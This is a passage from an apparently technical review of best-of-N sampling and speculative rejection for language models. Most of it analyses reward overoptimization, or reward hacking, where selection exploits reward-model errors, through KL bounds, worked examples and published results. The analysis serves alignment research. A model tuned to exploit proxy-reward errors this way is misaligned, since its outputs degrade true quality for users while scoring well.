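They also ran their method with and without rewriting on 50 MATH500 problems, starting both versions from the same drafts. The version without rewriting was their form of speculative rejection. With 10 candidates, the average best reward was 17.70 with rewriting and 17.34 without. With 30 candidates, it was 19.96 and 18.66. The difference varied widely between problems, and with only 50 problems, just the average difference at 30 candidates is clearly larger than chance would explain. At every number of candidates tested,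 the version with rewriting had the higher best reward more than twice as often as the version without. But rewriting also generated extra text, so this test doesn't show that it is a better use of tokens than starting more candidates.

Pu and colleagues prove that rewriting reduces the number of samples needed to find an acceptable response, and they estimate a gain of 1.28 to 1.36 times. But in their measurements, they count a response as acceptable if it ranks in about the top half. Ten ordinary samples almost always include one of those, so the estimate has little bearing on finding the best of thousands of samples.

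The main comparison also doesn't test the unusual part of speculative rejection, which is starting thousands of responses on one GPU and rejecting some when memory fills. Pu and colleagues instead set α to 0.5 and made cuts every 100 tokens. One hundred MATH500 responses at their limit of 500 tokens would take only about 7 gigabytes of cache, so the original algorithm would probably have rejected nothing. Their tests are evidence about pruning small pools, where a cut is more likely to remove the best candidate.

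Their objection is strongest for long reasoning, where one late mistake can spoil a good solution. It matters less for a first rejection after 64 tokens, because there is little text to save. Best-of-N already discards almost all the text it generates, so discarding text isn't a problem in itself. Rewriting is worthwhile only if an old response with a new ending is more likely to be selected than a fresh response that takes the same compute.

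### Choosing how many responses to draw

Another way to save compute is to finish every response but start fewer of them. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as the Pandora's Box problem from economics, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep the best one. Each response is a box with cost c and reward v. The best rule is to stop once the highest reward so far reaches a threshold τ, set so that one more draw would gain exactly its cost on average:

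$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(v - \tau, 0)\right] = c$$

For example, if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw subtracts 0.0002 from the final reward, the threshold is 0.98. Passing it takes 50 draws on average, and the winning reward averages 0.99. Best-of-N needs N = 99 for the same average, because it keeps drawing after an early high reward and stops after N draws even if all the rewards were low.

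Nobody knows the reward distribution in advance, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper tail from the responses generated so far. On 200 prompts from AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four language models and two reward models, their method needed 15–35% fewer responses than best-of-N for the same quality. Their quality measure stops rising at the estimated 99th percentile of a prompt's rewards, so the result is weak evidence about the extreme rewards that speculative rejection is designed to find.

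Drawing responses one at a time also makes the user wait. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, call this impractical for systems that can generate many responses in parallel. Their method draws at most two batches. After the first, it estimates how much a second would improve the reward and weighs that improvement against the extra compute and the expected wait. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy, so the method is then less likely to draw a second.

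Jacobson and colleagues tested the method in simulations with stored rewards and artificial delays. It matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer responses when waiting was not penalized. When waiting was penalized, the combined penalty for responses and waiting fell by 0% to 28.2%, with the largest reduction when a batch's delay grew in proportion to its size.

Jacobson and colleagues note that their rule could be combined with speculative rejection, since their rule sets how many responses to start and speculative rejection determines which to finish. A system could run speculative rejection once, check the best final reward, and run it again only if a better response seemed likely. The stopping rule would need some adjustment, because it estimates the reward distribution from a random sample of complete responses, and the responses that survive pruning score higher than a random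 sample would.

### Pruning without a reward model

Self-Truncation Best-of-N (ST-BoN), from *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), works without a reward model. It generates N responses until no two are identical, then continues all of them for another 20 tokens. At each of these steps, it computes one number per response that summarises how the language model's internal activations change from layer to layer, and picks the response whose number is closest to the others'. It then completes the response it picked most often and stops the rest. In one example with five responses, it chose after 38 tokens of a 359-token answer.

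The idea is similar to a majority vote. If several lines of reasoning agree, they are more likely to be right, and Wang and colleagues assume that agreement in the activations shows this early. They tested this on cases where only some of the five responses were correct, measuring how often the method chose a correct one. Selecting by activations did better than random choice, while selecting by comparing the texts did about as well as chance.

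The final version of *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports over 80% less memory, not counting the model's weights, and 50% less latency than full best-of-N. At equal performance, it reports a 70–80% reduction in a combined measure of memory and time. The first version reported a memory saving of over 90%, using a formula that left out the 20 extra tokens. Wang and colleagues used Hugging Face's generate() function for all their baselines and mostly tested N between 3 and 50.

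Their percentages can't be compared with the 16 to 32 GPUs of the 2024 experiments, because both the baselines and the goals differ. ST-BoN is useful when a task has no good reward model. On the MATH benchmark, it did slightly worse than best-of-N with a reward model trained for mathematics. ST-BoN looks for the most typical response, so adding samples improves its estimate of what is typical. Speculative rejection instead uses added samples to search for rare responses with very high rewards.

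## Does cheaper best-of-N make overoptimization worse?

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a response with a very high reward isn't always very good. The score the algorithm maximises is the proxy reward, and the quality it is supposed to measure is the true reward. Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, means selecting so hard on the proxy reward that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. For the same number of starting responses, speculative rejection selects no harder than best-of-N. But it makes thousands of starting responses practical on one GPU, and overoptimization is a bigger risk when N is large.

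### How a good reward model can pick a bad response

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model can produce only three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward mixes the true reward with an irrelevant feature that C has in abundance. The proxy looks excellent on ordinary output, where its correlation with the true reward is 0.88. But best-of-N returns C whenever C is among the samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. The average true reward rises from 0.74 for a single response to 0.84 at N = 4, because a few samples are enough to avoid B. By N = 120 it has fallen to 0.44, well below the average for a single response.

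A high correlation between proxy and true rewards doesn't always lead to a fall in true reward as N grows. If the two followed a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the winner's true reward would keep rising with N, only more slowly than its proxy reward. The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the highest scorers, as they are here.

### Measuring how hard best-of-N selects

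Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in an artificial setting. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, so the researchers could compute a true reward for every response. They tracked it against the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution π of selected responses has moved from the model's ordinary output p:

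$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(Y \mid X)}{p(Y \mid X)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-N, the gain in true reward followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The constants a and b varied smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Larger language models gained less from selection, but their true reward peaked at about the same KL divergence.

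The usual formula for best-of-N's KL divergence comes from ranks. If no two responses tie, the rank u of an ordinary response is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rank of the best of N has density Nu^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winner's rank gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The bound can be loose, as in the three-response example. Best-of-3,840 almost always returns C, so its KL divergence is about log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, while the formula gives 7.25. The formula is much closer when the model can write a huge number of responses, each very unlikely.

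The formula gives 3.80 nats for N = 120. Going from 120 to 3,840 responses multiplies N by 32 but increases d by only 38%, from 1.95 to 2.69. If the true reward peaks at N = 120, best-of-3,840 would lose about 15% of the peak gain on Gao and colleagues' curve. If it peaks at N = 3,840, best-of-120 would already achieve 92% of the peak gain. But the curve is an average fitted to one experimental setting, and results on a single prompt can be far worse, as in the three-response example.

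### What carries over to speculative rejection

Sun and colleagues do not analyse overoptimization, and the following derivation is not in their paper. Speculative rejection starts b_init responses and can at most match the proxy reward of best-of-b_init. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) similarly prove in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that using a different reward model to choose among n complete responses can't get a higher reward from the original model than best-of-n does.

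The KL bound carries over too, because the b_init responses would be independent samples if every stopped one had run to its end. Take any set A of responses that the model produces with probability t. A rule that picks one of N independent samples can return a member of A only if at least one sample is in A, so

$$P(\text{selected response} \in A) \le 1 - (1-t)^N$$

Best-of-N without ties reaches this limit when A contains the top-scoring fraction t. No other rule can concentrate its choices more than that, and by a standard result on convex functions (majorisation), no other rule can have a higher KL divergence either. Speculative rejection therefore stays within

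$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \log b_{\text{init}} - \frac{b_{\text{init}}-1}{b_{\text{init}}}$$

The bound is 5.91 nats at the released code's limit of 1,000 responses and 7.52 nats for 5,000. It doesn't depend on GPU time, so a run that takes about as much GPU time as best-of-120 can apply almost as much selection pressure as best-of-5,000.

The bound limits the selection pressure but doesn't show where the true reward peaks, which depends on the reward model's errors. A rule that selects for accuracy can have the same KL divergence as one that selects for length. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to be pessimistic about responses that its training data didn't support, then optimised a language model against it with no KL penalty. The resulting model had a large KL divergence from the original but still performed well.

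Early rejection also selects on the scores of partial responses, since a response must score well at every cut as well as at the end to be returned. If the reward model overrates confident openings, the survivors will tend to have them, even if they don't affect the final reward. Early rejection could therefore give a lower true reward than best-of-N at the same proxy reward. It could also give a higher one, because a response whose high score comes from a lucky ending is less likely to survive several earlier cuts. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

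### Guarantees when the reward model is wrong

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how far best-of-N can fall short of a better policy π*, measured in true reward. They assume that the reward model's squared error averages ε² over the language model's ordinary responses. They also define coverage, which is low when the language model already produces π*'s responses fairly often:

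$$C = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(Y \mid X)}{p(Y \mid X)}\right]$$

With rewards between 0 and R_max and a large enough N, the shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term covers the risk that no good response is among the samples, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers overoptimization, and it becomes 5.7 times larger when N goes from 120 to 3,840. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss does grow like the second term, so this growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. These are worst cases, and a real reward model with the same average error may do much less harm.

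The second term also applies to speculative rejection, with N = b_init. It depends only on the fact that picking one of N samples can't make any response more than N times as likely as before, which is still true when some samples stop early. The relevant error is still that on complete responses. The first term needs a new proof, because speculative rejection can discard a good response before finishing it.

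Even with the best N, best-of-N's guaranteed shortfall shrinks only like ε^(2/3) as the reward model's error ε falls, while the theoretically optimal shortfall shrinks like ε. Huang and colleagues reach the optimum with InferenceTimePessimism, which sets a threshold from the sampled rewards and returns a response with probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the threshold. This makes a response with an extreme score only somewhat more likely to be returned than one with a high score, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

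They tested both methods with the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary responses:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
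| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 was worse than not selecting. With the two strongest, it still gave large gains, and the pessimistic method had no clear advantage even though the researchers tuned its settings for each case. A better reward model seems to help more here than a more careful selection rule. Speculative rejection also couldn't simply apply the pessimistic rule to its finished responses, because the threshold calculation requires an ordinary random sample, and the responses that remain after rejection score higher than such a sample.

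Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success with the win rate, the probability that the selected response beats an ordinary one. They use this measure because, they argue, people usually compare responses instead of giving them numerical rewards. They measure the reward model's error by ε_pw, roughly how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two ordinary responses is better. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

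The bound still includes a term for overoptimization, which grows like Nε_pw. A win rate can't differ by more than 1, so at N = 3,840 the bound is informative only if the reward model errs on fewer than about one pair in 3,840, even ignoring the logarithm. Reward models disagree with people far more often than that. The theorem therefore explains why moderate values of N work well, but it is uninformative at the sizes speculative rejection was designed for.

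Most of this proof also applies to speculative rejection. One step assumes that best-of-N has the highest proxy reward of any rule using the same batch, which fails when the algorithm rejects the response that would have won. Adding one term to the bound, equal to the proxy win rate lost through early rejection, fixes this step. That term is small if the returned response is still near the top of the batch. The proof that no method can do better would need more work, since it covers only methods that score complete responses.

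Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M. With N = 3,840 and M = 120, it picks at random from the best 32. Its overoptimization term depends on M, so raising N doesn't increase it. But with M fixed, drawing more samples mainly makes the cutoff more accurate instead of finding rarer responses, so there is little reason to start thousands.

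### Finding the peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N's expected true reward changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This result is narrower than the paper's title and the word "inevitability" in the main theorem's name suggest. The proof requires selection to shift steadily towards higher proxy rewards as N increases, and it treats the true reward as a function of the proxy reward's percentile.

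A single peak is easy to search for. Their algorithm HedgeTune takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to percentiles u, and solves for the N at which the true reward r_t stops rising:

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

The true rewards can come from a stronger but more expensive judge, and the calibration happens only once. HedgeTune found the peak in an artificial test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, where the proxy reward was inaccurate only for the highest-scoring responses. Khalaf and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, using small proxy reward models of 44 million parameters and a larger reward model to supply the true rewards. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell, and an ordinary search over settings could find a good N. In others, the proxy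 was so poor that the best choice was not to select among the responses.

The single-peak theorem doesn't automatically cover speculative rejection. Two responses with the same final reward can have different chances of being returned because their openings scored differently, so the final percentile alone no longer determines that chance. The true reward could in principle peak more than once as b_init grows. A user could still choose b_init by running the algorithm at several values and having a better judge score the results.

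Using several reward models is another precaution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and that they require a lot of compute. Speculative rejection could reduce that compute by using the ensemble only for the final comparison, when 120 of the original 3,840 responses remain in the idealised run.

### Refusing to return the least bad response

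Best-of-N always returns a response, even if every candidate is poor. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) address this by letting labellers reject all the responses to a prompt and training the reward model to score acceptable responses above zero. A system can then decline to answer when no candidate scores above zero.

A fixed threshold of zero becomes less safe as N grows, because more bad responses can receive a mistakenly high score. Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier that supplied the true reward. Across 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable responses that passed the reward model's threshold rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. The mean true reward improved over the same range, so an average can hide such failures.

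Their remedy raises the threshold with N. If F is the distribution of rewards on prompts that the model usually gets wrong, the threshold is

$$\tau_N = \max\left\{F^{-1}\left(F(0)^{1/N}\right),\, 0\right\}$$

This keeps the chance of approving any response to a hard prompt about the same as when only one response is sampled. With two batches of 16 and the adjusted thresholds, wrong approvals fell from 210 to 63, while the mean true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

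Rho and Lee say their method is compatible with speculative rejection but leave combining the two to future work. The threshold for N = b_init would be safe to use, since the returned response never scores above the best of the full batch. Calibrating it would be harder. If 95% of best-of-N responses to hard prompts score below zero, the threshold is at about the top 1 in 600 responses for N = 32 and the top 1 in 75,000 for N = 3,840. Estimating the second threshold takes a very large sample.

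### What GPT-4-Turbo preferred

The comparisons in the 2024 paper are the closest thing to a measurement of true reward for speculative rejection itself. Sun and colleagues selected responses with the reward model ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B, then had GPT-4-Turbo compare them with the output of best-of-120. The table gives win rates in per cent, followed in brackets by length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. The "full agreement" column, which is not from the paper, shows the win rate N/(N + 120) that best-of-N would have against a separate batch of 120 if the judge always agreed with the reward model.

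| Method | Full agreement | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-240 | 66.7 | 60.7 (60.1) | 50.5 (50.3) | 49.9 (52.9) |
| Best-of-480 | 80.0 | 61.3 (61.8) | 58.9 (59.9) | 50.5 (53.1) |
| Best-of-960 | 88.9 | 67.5 (68.1) | 59.2 (60.3) | 50.4 (51.6) |
| Best-of-1,920 | 94.1 | 75.2 (76.3) | 60.6 (61.1) | 51.9 (53.1) |
| Best-of-3,840 | 97.0 | 76.1 (77.2) | 59.2 (57.9) | 53.4 (54.0) |
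| Speculative rejection, α = 0.5 | – | 69.4 (73.3) | 73.6 (77.9) | 55.5 (58.8) |

On Llama-3-8B, the win rate of best-of-N levels off at 59–61% from N = 480 onwards, although its average proxy reward must keep rising. This could mean that true reward is nearing a peak, or that the judge does not distinguish well between responses that are all fairly good. The small drop at N = 3,840 is not evidence of a decline, since each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points if these comparisons used the same 100 prompts as the main experiments.

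Speculative rejection's 73.6% on the same model is harder to explain. The b_init bound doesn't rule it out, because it limits only the proxy reward. Perhaps the repeated cuts favoured responses that were good throughout, and GPT-4-Turbo preferred those. That explanation fits poorly with the Mistral-7B results, where speculative rejection scored 69.4% and best-of-1,920 scored 75.2%, although that gap could be chance. Or the two programs may have used different sampling settings or length limits, which would also fit the suspicious perplexity result for the Instruct model.

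Controlling for length raises speculative rejection's win rate by 3 to 4 points on all three models. This suggests its responses were often shorter than best-of-120's, perhaps because short answers that finish early are compared with unfinished text. The method therefore probably didn't win by exploiting a preference for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models are especially prone to exaggerating length.

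Sun and colleagues tested only one setting of speculative rejection per language model in these comparisons. They did not measure an overoptimization curve, which would require the true reward, or a good judge's estimate of it, at many values of b_init.
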